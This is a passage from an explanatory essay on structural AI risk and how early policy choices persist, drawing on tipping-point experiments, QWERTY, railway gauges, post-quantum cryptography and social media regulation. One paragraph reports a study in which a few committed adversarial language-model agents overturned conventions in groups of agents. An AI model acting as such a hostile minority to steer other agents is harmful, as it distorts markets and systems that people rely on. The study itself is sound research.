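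The critique identifies a real gap, because Kulveit and colleagues say little about resistance beyond suggesting that AI-equipped security forces could suppress it. But most of Jedlička's examples involve people who were still needed. The writers could strike because studios couldn't yet make good scripts without them. This suggests that resistance will work better if it comes early, as supporters of early safeguards believe.

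Jedlička's best historical example supports both sides. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830. Neither group stopped mechanisation for long. But Acemoglu and Robinson count both among the disturbances that led to the Reform Act of 1832. That political change lasted, though it mainly gave the vote to the middle class and left most of the rioters without it.

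Jedlička accepts that people could still lose their influence, and that the process might run for a long time before unrest interrupts it. The paper's argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it gives no way to estimate when resistance would succeed or how long people can safely wait to act.

### Whether the window has already narrowed

Other critics accept most of the argument but think the public's ability to reason about politics was already declining before people began delegating much to AI. That would leave less time to win safeguards than Kulveit and colleagues imply. An international survey of adult skills found that the share of Americans at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. That is worrying, but literacy is only a rough guide to political judgement.

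These critics also cite a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002. It found that ordinary citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Later researchers found in the same data that middle-income and rich Americans had disagreed on only about a tenth of the questions, and that the middle-income group got its way on nearly half of those. The public's influence may therefore have been weak before AI, but it is hard to say how weak.

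If the critics are right, limiting what people delegate to AI wouldn't be enough to restore the public's influence, because AI didn't cause the original decline. Reformers would also have to improve schools, news media and the rules on money in politics, which would take years. In the meantime, they would need to choose safeguards that don't depend on a well-informed public to defend them.

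## The case for small pushes at sensitive points

If the public has little influence left, reformers need to use it where it will achieve the most. Supporters of the fifth position look for sensitive intervention points, which are places or moments where a modest push produces a disproportionate and lasting change. In the earlier example of technologies A and B, one such point came when A was two users ahead and the next adopter could settle the contest.

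### Where to push

The best-known guide to sensitive points is *Places to Intervene in a System* (Meadows, 1999), in which the environmental scientist Donella Meadows ranked twelve kinds of intervention by effectiveness. Changing numbers, such as tax rates, ranks lowest, although much political argument is about them. Changing stocks, delays and feedback loops ranks higher, and changing who has access to information, what the rules are and who can change them ranks higher still. Near the top are changes to a system's goals and the beliefs behind them. By this ranking, a higher tax on AI profits would usually do less than requiring employers to publish how many beginners they train.

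One of Meadows's examples was a 1986 US law that made factories publish their toxic emissions but set no limits on them. Reported emissions fell by about 40% in four years, though part of the fall came from changes in reporting. Meadows described her ranking of leverage points as tentative and based on experience, and warned that people often find the right point but push in the wrong direction. The most powerful leverage points are also the hardest to change. For example, changing a country's economic goals would have a large effect, but nobody can do it with a small push.

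Farmer, Hepburn and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitive intervention points in the post-carbon transition*, looked for places where a small push might have a large effect. They distinguish a "kick", which moves a system without changing its rules, from a "shift", which changes the rules. A kick is like pushing a ball over a ridge, and it works best when the ball is already near the top. A shift is more like reshaping the hill.

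Farmer and colleagues' main example of a kick is government support for solar power. Buyers who look only at today's price will choose the cheaper established fuel, so a new technology can stay expensive indefinitely. Governments subsidised solar panels, and from 1990 the panels' costs fell by 10% a year while installations grew by 26% a year. Fossil fuels have had far more investment, but their costs have changed little in a century. Farmer and colleagues therefore want to concentrate money on technologies that get cheaper with investment, which conflicts with Collingridge's advice to keep several options alive. The solar subsidies lasted decades, so this kick was small only relative to the world's energy system.

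Their example of a shift is the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008. It committed the country to cutting emissions by 80% by 2050 and created an expert committee to propose five-year carbon budgets and report to Parliament. A government that falls short now faces public criticism and possible legal challenges. A few campaigners, academics and politicians drafted the act, and it passed almost unanimously. Emissions fell sharply over the next decade, though the act was only one of the causes. The Conservative Party, which had supported it, promised in 2025 to repeal it, so even a successful shift may need defending.

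The other two examples, a change to accounting rules and protest, were less certain. The oil company Total reported in 2017 that assuming a price of $72 a barrel instead of $80 would cut the value of its assets by more than $4 billion. If accounting rules made every oil company assume lower prices, investors might stop funding new fields. Protests such as Greta Thunberg's school strikes might change politics quickly if a silent majority already agreed with the strikers.

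Otto, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth's climate by 2050*, surveyed experts and then searched the literature for supporting evidence. They chose six "social tipping elements", parts of society where a small change could set off a large one: energy, cities, financial markets, moral norms, education and information about emissions. They thought a change in financial markets could begin within hours, but that a change in moral norms would take 30 to 40 years to trigger, well beyond their limit of about 15 years.

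The experts were not very confident either. On a scale from 1 to 6, no group of proposals averaged more than 4, or "rather confident". They rarely put a number on a threshold, and some of their descriptions only restate the outcome, such as a worldview spreading from a minority of key people to a majority, which would not help a government tell how close it was to the threshold.

### How one decision can tip a group

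A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change sets off a large, self-reinforcing one. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the standard model in 1978. Suppose ten audit offices compete on price, and each will stop training juniors once enough of the others have stopped. The first will stop whatever the others do, the second will stop after one other has, the third after two others, and so on. When the first office stops, the second does too, then the third, until no office trains juniors.

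Now suppose a small grant leads the fourth office to wait until four others have stopped, instead of three. The first three stop as before, but no other office's threshold is met, so the remaining seven keep training. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a survey of average attitudes would hardly distinguish the two cases.

The same grant would save only one training scheme if it went to the tenth office, and none if it went to the fourth after all ten had closed their schemes. The seven remaining schemes are also fragile, because if a new owner closed any one of them, the other six would close too. In this model, a reformer needs to know which office to help and to help it before it closes its scheme, but acting much earlier brings no further benefit.

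In the model, each office that stops training makes it harder for the others to continue. It might instead make it easier, because qualified staff become scarcer and any office that still trains them gains an advantage. If that effect were stronger, the decline would slow by itself and there would be no tipping point.

### What the experiments found

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a committed minority can overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people instructed to keep using a different name.

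In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, where it made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% had switched. In one pair of groups, one extra person in the minority was enough to change the outcome.

Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to apply everywhere. In their model, for example, a larger minority is needed when people remember more past rounds. The participants also had no reason to care which name won. In a market, people may have paid for equipment that only works with the old choice, and a large customer counts for more than a small one. In a legislature, a committed quarter normally loses the vote. The result seems most relevant to working habits, such as whether accountants routinely check what an AI system has written.

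*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) describes an experiment in which people had a reason to want change. The 1,020 students played in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, the students met in pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one by one they came to earn more from green, and they all knew this. If a pair chose different colours, both students paid a penalty, which was larger for someone whose choice was rare in the group.

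In the model, the tipping threshold is 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*, where *b* is what people gain by choosing the colour they prefer and *p* is the largest penalty. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 10, the threshold is 40%. If the gain doubles to 4, the threshold falls to 30%. Some people will move sooner because they expect their example to speed up the change. If someone expects to bring it forward by *g* rounds, their threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(1 + *g*)*b*/*p*. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 10, a person who expects to bring it forward by four rounds has a threshold of zero and will go first.

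None of the six groups with a threshold of 43% abandoned blue, even when nearly everyone would have gained by switching. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 30% by raising the gain, or to 23% by reducing the penalty, 11 of 12 groups switched. Students in six more groups set the penalty themselves and chose a high one, which made the average threshold 40%, and only one group switched. Even students who wanted green raised the penalty, apparently to avoid the losses of a messy transition.

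Information could free a group from this trap. With the threshold still at 43%, a poll or an announcement of what most people preferred led to change in nine of 12 groups, according to the working paper. A later summary, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, reports ten. Faster news of what others were doing led to change in only one of six groups, perhaps because it quickly discouraged the people who went first. Most of those who led a change would have earned more if everyone had kept choosing blue.

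These findings apply more readily to markets, where firms also weigh a gain against what they would lose by standing out. If most audit offices wanted to keep training juniors but feared that rivals would undercut them, they might learn from a published survey that they could act together. But everyone in the experiment eventually wanted the same thing, whereas a company that profits from the existing arrangement may never want change and can lobby for laws that make it harder.

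Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with language model agents, usually 24 at a time. Each agent gained 100 points if it chose the same letter as its partner and lost 50 if it didn't. It could see its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the agents agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

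The researchers then added agents that always chose a different letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter even when no such agents were added. Agents that showed no preference on their first move could still develop a shared preference by playing together.

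This has little bearing on legislation, but it matters for markets where agents deal with one another. Testing a single agent may not reveal how a group of them will behave, and a few hostile agents might be able to change a group's habits. A threshold measured on one model may not hold for another, and all four models are now more than two years old. Each group also consisted of copies of a single model, whereas agents in a real market would come from several companies.

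### Is everything a tipping point?

Manjana Milkoreit, a political scientist who had helped define social tipping points, argued in 2023 that researchers were overusing the term, often applying it before they had shown that a change met the definition. Some famous examples are easy to recognise only afterwards. Otto and colleagues cite Martin Luther, whose writings reached a public that was ready for them and started a worldwide movement. But the Czech preacher Jan Hus had attacked some of the same abuses a century earlier, and the Church had him burned. If the only evidence that Luther's public was ready is that he succeeded, the explanation can't be tested.

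Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that none of their four examples came from people deliberately searching for sensitive points. The examples show that such points may exist, but not that anyone can find new ones by looking for them. Even in hindsight, it can be hard to identify which push caused a change. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (2022) points out that a law may trigger a change in norms but itself result from attitudes that were already changing.

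In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), including Milkoreit, respond to the criticism that "tipping point" is overused by defining it more strictly. Under their definition, a tipping point needs feedback that keeps the change going, a threshold where that feedback takes over, and persistence, meaning the change is hard to reverse. They treat cases that lack one of these as important transitions but not tipping points.

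The feedback test depends on how many others each new adopter persuades. If the average is 0.8, a campaign that wins over 100 firms will gain another 80, then 64, and so on, until adoption levels off at a total of 500, which is still a good result. If the average is 1.2, adoption will keep growing until something else limits it. A reformer who mistakes the first case for the second will stop campaigning too soon.

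Prediction is a harder problem. Otto and colleagues accept that nobody can say exactly when or where a social tipping point will come. Andreoni and colleagues' model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 groups, but the researchers knew the gains and penalties because they had designed the game. Supporters can reply that a push that takes little effort doesn't need an accurate forecast. If it takes 1 unit of effort and success would bring 100 units of benefit, a 5% chance of success is enough to justify it. But an equal chance of doing 100 units of harm would cancel the expected benefit, so whether the effect is good or bad matters as much as how large it is.

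Another objection is that this way of thinking neglects politics. Critics of Otto and colleagues argued in 2020 that their proposals needed a better account of how change happens, including the role of social movements. Otto, Donges and colleagues fully agreed in *Reply to Smith et al* (2020), and noted that climate policy had lagged even though more than 90% of people surveyed in most European countries believed the climate was changing. They left open how public concern becomes law when powerful interests oppose it.

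### Candidates for AI

Nobody seems to have measured a tipping threshold for a structural AI risk, so any list of sensitive points is partly guesswork. Technical standards for AI agents may be one, because each new user gives others a reason to adopt the same standard. Default settings, liability, insurance and government purchasing may be others.

Defaults can have large effects. In a 2001 study of an American company, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of new employees joined the pension plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 49% when they had to sign up. An AI tool for offices could, by default, prompt staff to write down their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer, which might help them keep their skills. A few suppliers could introduce this for millions of people.

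That would be a sensitive point in the everyday sense, but probably not a tipping point. One employee who keeps a default gives the next employee little extra reason to keep it, and the supplier can reverse the default in an update. Suppliers that charge by usage also have a reason to choose defaults that lead people to rely on AI more.

Liability law is a shift in Farmer and colleagues' sense, since it changes who pays for harm. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product for which manufacturers can be liable. One successful claim could show other victims how to sue and lead companies to change their behaviour before anyone sues them, though it is unclear how many claims this would take. Liability does little about losses that have no identifiable victim, and it might concentrate the industry further if only the largest companies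 could afford the risk. Some employers might protect themselves by having a person sign off every AI decision without giving that person time to check it.

Insurance could help prevent some harms. An insurer that covers an office against lost business could charge less if the staff can still work when the AI provider fails. That would reward the office for keeping skilled people. As claims came in, insurers would learn to price the risk better, which could make cover cheaper and attract more customers.

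Insurers could instead stop covering AI risks. A flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers often withdraw from risks like that. After the attacks of September 2001, many stopped covering terrorism until Congress agreed to share the losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. If most insurers adopt these, premiums will give companies no reason to reduce the risks that the exclusions cover.

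Government purchasing looks more promising. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power, which encouraged manufacturers to build power-saving features into their ordinary products. An agency buying AI today could insist on being able to move its records to another supplier and on keeping enough trained staff to run the service without AI for a week. Suppliers might let all their customers move their records, because maintaining two versions of a product is expensive, but the staffing rule would spread only if other buyers copied it.

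The government's influence depends on its share of a supplier's sales. That share may be small for the biggest AI companies but large for a firm that sells software to courts. Strict contract terms could also drive out small suppliers and leave the government more dependent on a few large ones. Later governments can use the same power for other purposes. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's definition of ideological neutrality.

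An agency could test for self-reinforcement before relying on it. It could put the staffing rule into 20 contracts, count how many other organisations adopt the rule voluntarily, and then count how many more copy those adopters. If each round brings in fewer organisations than the one before, the rule will not spread widely by itself, and the government will have to extend it by law.

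## How long early choices last: the historical evidence

The case for acting early depends on early choices lasting, and Arthur's model can't show how often they do. Economists have looked for evidence in keyboards, cities, railways and laboratory markets. Some choices lasted more than a century after the reasons for them had disappeared, and others were undone in a weekend.

### The QWERTY keyboard

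The most famous supposed case is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985), the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to stop the machine's typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. The machine cost $125 and sold badly, with probably no more than about 5,000 in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines without typebars avoided jamming altogether, and some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

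By the mid-1890s, however, the industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. Firms wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most firms had, so each group's choices reinforced the other's. Retraining a typist was expensive, but manufacturers could cheaply put different keys on a new machine, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

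David thought the industry had standardised on the wrong system. August Dvorak had patented a rival keyboard layout in the 1930s, and according to David, US Navy tests in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Few employers would pay for retraining, though, because typists could take the skill to another firm. David added that one case could not show how much of the economy works this way.

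In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis agreed that QWERTY had lasted but denied that anyone had shown it to be worse. The Navy test, in which production reportedly rose by about 74%, took place while Dvorak was the Navy's efficiency expert (Library of Congress, 2023). He also held the patent. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the Navy had averaged several early and late scores for the QWERTY typists but not for the Dvorak typists, which made the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller.

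In 1956 Earle Strong ran another test for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. The typists who switched to Dvorak needed 100 hours of training to regain their old speed, according to *Dvorak keyboard layout*. Strong then gave them further training alongside equally able QWERTY typists. He found no benefit from the new layout, and the government kept QWERTY.

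Strong's groups had only ten people each, and critics accused him of bias too. But Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that other research up to the 1970s also found little or no advantage for Dvorak. Even if Dvorak were 5% faster, a typist would need 2,000 hours of typing, or about a year of full-time work, to make up for 100 hours of retraining. Retraining might make sense for a professional typist, but not for most people who use a keyboard.

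QWERTY could have won because of its early history even if it was no worse than its rivals. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested several stories about the layout's origins and found strong support for David's and Arthur's arguments. But Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, say that David's article spread misconceptions, including the idea that the layout is inefficient.

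Retraining may not be the main obstacle to switching. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) points out that a Dvorak user has to change the settings on every borrowed computer. A government can pay once for retraining, but this inconvenience continues for as long as most other people use QWERTY.

### Which mistakes early action could prevent

Liebowitz and Margolis, who had challenged the keyboard story five years earlier, distinguished three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). The distinction matters for timing because an early intervention can reliably improve the outcome only if someone knows, or could find out, which choice is better.

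| Degree | What happened | What choosing differently at the start could have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| First | The choice lasted, but no alternative was better | Nothing |
| Second | An alternative proved better, but nobody could have known this in time | A better outcome, but only by luck |
| Third | People knew or could have learned that an alternative was better, and had a workable way to get it | A better outcome |

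David's account of QWERTY is a claim of third-degree path dependence, because he blames uncoordinated decisions for an error that coordination could have avoided. If the Dvorak layout is no better, QWERTY is a case of first-degree path dependence, and nobody missed an opportunity to choose a better layout.

Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable errors are rare in markets because they expect investors to back a better technology through a slow start. In one of Arthur's examples, technology B becomes worth more than A only as adoption grows. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that with 100 adopters, B's owner could afford to spend 2,090 on attracting the first users and A's owner only 1,450, so B could win despite its slow start.

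They also describe how Sony's Betamax video recorder had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format overtook it within months after the electronics company RCA launched a four-hour VHS machine in 1977, because buyers wanted longer recordings. Betamax's early lead gave it little protection when most households had not yet bought a recorder.

Pierson's objection is that nobody can patent a good institution. It also applies to structural AI risk, since no investor could collect the benefit of preserving a profession's skills. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their conclusion to private markets and say less is known about other settings.

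Their standard for a workable alternative is also demanding, because they don't count staying put as an error if organising a switch would cost more than it gained. An arrangement could therefore become "efficient" simply by becoming too expensive to leave. However, they accept that an error was avoidable if people could have corrected it earlier, even if nobody can now. Supporters of early action want to prevent this situation.

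A government can follow Collingridge's advice and make second-degree errors easier to correct, though it can't reliably prevent them by picking a winner. Suppose everyone adopts A, and there is a 40% chance that B will turn out to be worth 100 more. If switching costs 150, nobody will switch. An early rule that costs 10 and cuts the switching cost to 60 would let people gain 40 whenever B proves better. Its average benefit is 16, which exceeds its cost. With these numbers, the rule is worth adopting if the chance that B is better is above 25%, even though nobody can tell in advance which technology will be better.

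### Cities and laboratory markets

In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin studied American settlements that grew up beside river rapids, such as Richmond, Virginia. Boats couldn't pass the rapids, so traders had to unload goods and carry them around, a practice called portage. Commerce gathered at these sites, and some mills used the falls for power. Both advantages became obsolete long ago, but the sites are still more densely populated than comparable places nearby.

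By contrast, Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) that most Japanese cities regained their earlier place in the ranking of city sizes within about 15 years of the American bombing in the Second World War. The bombing had destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 cities. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their previous growth trends.

Japanese cities may have recovered from the bombing because of permanent advantages such as harbours and flat land, in which case the accidents of their founding may never have mattered much. Or they may have recovered because people returned to land they owned and expected their neighbours to do the same, in which case the original choice of site was durable enough to survive the bombing. Davis and Weinstein leaned towards natural advantages, but the bombing left property rights and many transport routes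 in place, so their evidence doesn't rule out the other explanation.

Rapids gave a settlement a real advantage for decades, so neither study shows a trivial event deciding a city's future. Together the studies suggest that a temporary advantage can have lasting effects if it exists while people are deciding where to settle, and that even a violent shock may change little once they have settled. A longer interruption can have a lasting effect, though. Germany's main air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt after the country's division and stayed there after reunification in 1990. By then, airlines and passengers had spent decades building their routes around Frankfurt.

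Laboratory markets have been easier to redirect. In 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan asked volunteers to choose between competing platforms, one better than the other, and found no groups that stayed with the inferior one. They concluded that the danger of a QWERTY-style trap "lies more in the minds of theorists". *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes this conclusion with approval.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the volunteers had no equipment to replace or years of training to lose. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, people who switched early faced a large penalty, and no group in the hardest version switched without help. The two results suggest that people usually move to a better option when they lose little by switching, but may stay where they are when the first to switch lose a lot.

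### Changing together

By the 1880s, most railways in the American South used track five feet wide, about three inches wider than on many northern lines. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, explains that railway companies are reluctant to change their gauge unless neighbouring railways change too. Where the gauges met, companies lifted the cars and changed their wheels.

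In February 1886 the southern companies agreed to convert together. Over two days from 31 May, tens of thousands of workers moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track. They had already removed many of the spikes and prepared much of the rolling stock.

No government ordered the change. Many of the companies belonged to a cartel that set freight rates, so they already had a way to negotiate and enforce an agreement. The economist Daniel Gross found that the conversion moved freight from steamships to railways but did not lower prices, probably because the cartel kept the savings. A review of Douglas Puffert's history of railway gauges, quoted in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein 2010), describes railway companies elsewhere trying to lock in the gauge they preferred.

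In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters wanted to keep driving on the left, but parliament voted in 1963 to switch to the right. Before dawn on Sunday 3 September 1967, drivers stopped, crossed to the right and set off again at five o'clock. People in neighbouring countries already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suited driving on the right. Car ownership was rising quickly, so a later change would have been more expensive.

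In both cases, someone had the authority to set a date, everyone knew what they were changing to, and the physical change was manageable. Few people stood to lose permanently, which also mattered. Swedish bus operators needed doors on the other side of their vehicles, but no industry depended on driving on the left for its income.

Sweden had to switch on a single date because drivers can't change sides of the road gradually. The railways could change wheels where the track gauges met, which kept freight moving but also made it easier to put off the conversion. A converter can therefore make it easier to leave an old standard while also reducing the pressure to do so.

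### The move to new cryptography

A much larger coordinated exit is under way. Most online services rely on public-key cryptography, which lets computers agree on secret keys and check digital signatures. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the usual methods, so the US standards agency NIST published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, in 2024.

The original timetable for moving to post-quantum cryptography was slow. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft plan for NIST, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) gave 2035 as the main target for federal systems. They noted that a new standard has historically needed 10 to 20 years to reach full use. It takes this long because companies have to build the standard into products, which other organisations then buy and install.

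Moody and colleagues also give a rule for when to start the transition. If data must stay secret for *X* years and the transition takes *Y* years, it should begin at least *X* + *Y* years before someone can break the old system. For records that must stay secret for 15 years and a transition that takes ten, that means starting at least 25 years before the break. The secrecy period counts because spies can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it later, and abandoning the old standard would not protect anything they have already copied.

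The US relaxed its timetable for adopting the new post-quantum cryptography standards before tightening it. In January 2025 President Biden told agencies to adopt them as soon as practicable, but President Trump removed that instruction in June, as Livesay (2025) reported in *Trump administration revises post-quantum cryptography taskings in new cyber EO*. A year later Trump set firm deadlines in *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), an order that named quantum computers, not AI, as the threat. The most important federal systems, apart from national security systems, must use the new methods for key establishment by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031.

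AI then gave organisations another reason to hurry. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses their models had found and brought their own transitions forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Three days earlier, in the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), eight large technology companies had backed the government's call for faster upgrades.

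These announcements changed voluntary plans more than legal deadlines. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January, but that rule was already in place. The rule is still useful because it stops agencies from buying equipment they would soon have to replace.

This exit has a good chance of succeeding because the replacements already exist and can run alongside the old methods. Many network protocols let two computers negotiate which method to use. Some hybrid systems combine an old method with a new one and are designed to stay secure as long as either remains unbroken. But there are far more owners than there were southern railway companies, and some devices can't be updated. Anthropic and OpenAI are well funded, so even if they finish on time, it will still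 be unclear how long a hospital or a water company would need.

The new standards may also need replacing one day. Otto reports that Anthropic had just published research that weakened its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of them, although it had found no practical way to break either. The weaknesses announced on 5 December are separate and don't affect the new standards. US officials now stress that cryptography should be easy to replace as well as strong. Like the early rule in the example of A and B, easy replacement protects against mistakes that nobody can yet identify.

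### What to measure in AI

Well-known cases are a biased sample because people write more about standards that lasted than about ones that disappeared. Even so, several features distinguish the choices that lasted from those that people managed to abandon.

| Feature | Persistence is more likely if | Escape is more likely if | What to measure in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of being different | It recurs with every exchange | A converter removes most of it | Extra work for firms that use a less common system |
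| Skills and equipment | They suit only the old choice | They work with either choice | Time and money needed to change supplier |
| Authority | Many owners must agree | One body can set a date | Who can require a change, and for how many users |
| Losers | A powerful group loses for good | Most people end up no worse off | Revenue that suppliers would lose |

An organisation's routines can last as long as its equipment. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, likened an organisation's internal communication codes and channels to long-lived machinery. An office that has rewritten its procedures around an AI system might therefore find it hard to return to the old ones, even if the software is easy to cancel.

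This history supports early action on choices that many separate owners would have to reverse, or that people spend years learning to use. Waiting is safer where converters exist or one authority can set a date for the switch. For people preparing for a crisis, the Japanese cities show that a shock may only lead everyone to rebuild what they had, although the cryptography case suggests that a shock can speed up a change when it is already clear what to change to. Small interventions in converters and purchasing rules look promising. The evidence is weakest on whether powerful groups will block safeguards, because few people had much to lose from narrower track or driving on the right.

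Regular drills would provide better evidence about AI. Each year, a sample of organisations could move one AI-dependent task to another supplier, and another task back to staff, and record the time, cost and errors. If the difficulty rose steeply as their use of AI deepened, delay would make later changes much harder, as in Arthur's model. If the difficulty stayed about the same for several years, governments would have more time to act.

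Researchers could also follow customers after a long outage or the withdrawal of a popular model. If most returned to their old supplier within a year, the reason might be habit or the supplier's better service. To tell which, researchers would need customers to rate both services while using the replacement. If customers preferred the replacement but went back because their partners or software required the old system, that would be strong evidence of lock-in.

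## What social media shows about acting late

People who want early rules for AI often cite social media as a warning, and they are partly right that governments waited until billions of people were using the platforms and then found them very hard to change. But the US Congress had passed two of the most important rules by 1998, more than five years before Facebook existed, and both are still in force.

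### When governments could have set the rules

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for an anonymous message accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. The court decided that Prodigy was a publisher because it screened its message boards for offensive posts. An earlier court had ruled that a rival that didn't screen posts wasn't liable, so moderating nothing seemed the safest policy. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, proposed a solution with the support of online services. It became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post.

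About one American adult in seven was online in 1995, and feeds that choose posts to hold people's attention were about a decade away. In 1997 a federal appeals court read Section 230 broadly, protecting sites from liability for users' posts even after someone had told them that a post was false. Congress has made only one major exception since, in 2018, for sex trafficking.

Lawmakers had better evidence for the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, had examined 212 children's websites and found that 89% collected personal information from children and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over this. The FTC and campaigners such as the Center for Media Education asked for a law. The Act required sites to get a parent's permission before collecting data from children under 13. Edward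 Markey, one of the law's sponsors, had wanted a limit of 16, but companies and civil liberties groups objected. He later said he had known that 13 was too young.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act applies to a site for general audiences only if its operator actually knows that a user is under 13. Platforms therefore had a reason to ban younger children in their terms of service, but little reason to check anyone's age. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, 55% of parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and most of those parents had helped to create it. The law's age limit was meant for data collection but had become the usual minimum age for social media, and Congress has never raised it.

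In 2012 Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees, about 30 million users and no revenue. Few people objected, and the FTC closed its review without taking action. In emails that Congress published in 2020, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had given neutralising a potential competitor as one reason for such purchases, though he took this back less than an hour later.

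Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 met more opposition. Two privacy groups asked the FTC to halt the deal because WhatsApp had promised not to use its customers' data for advertising. The FTC let it proceed with a warning to keep that promise. The European Commission also approved the deal, after Facebook said it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services. In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would begin linking accounts. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it but left the merger in place.

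Congress also had several chances to pass a comprehensive privacy law, but it had not passed one by 2025. The FTC asked for one in 2000, after finding that only 20% of the commercial websites it sampled met its basic privacy standards, but new leadership dropped the request the next year. President Obama proposed a privacy bill of rights in 2012. In 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, which should have opened a policy window. In 2022 a House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor, partly because Californians feared it would override their stronger state law.

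### Users who wish everyone would leave

A regulator who judged these platforms by usage would have concluded that people were glad to have them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this inference in 2023 with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then repeated the question, asking students to assume that other participants had also received an offer to leave. Finally, they asked what each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at their university to leave together.

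| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| This student, after others have received an offer to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

On these figures, the average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus used TikTok. Leaving while others stayed would make that user another $55 worse off, so they stay. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to leave. The researchers found no such trap for navigation apps, which suggests the students weren't simply hostile to technology.

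*Product market traps in social media*, a later policy paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports why people kept using a platform they wished did not exist. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users.

The exact figures are uncertain. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen to leave. When the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, far fewer than would have paid for a four-week break. Some of the researchers also founded a company that organises group breaks from social media.

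The trap makes early evidence misleading, because a platform's first users mostly enjoy it and the share who wish it didn't exist grows as it spreads. Breaking up a large platform might not help, because people can feel left out of several small networks as easily as one big one.

### How large is the harm?

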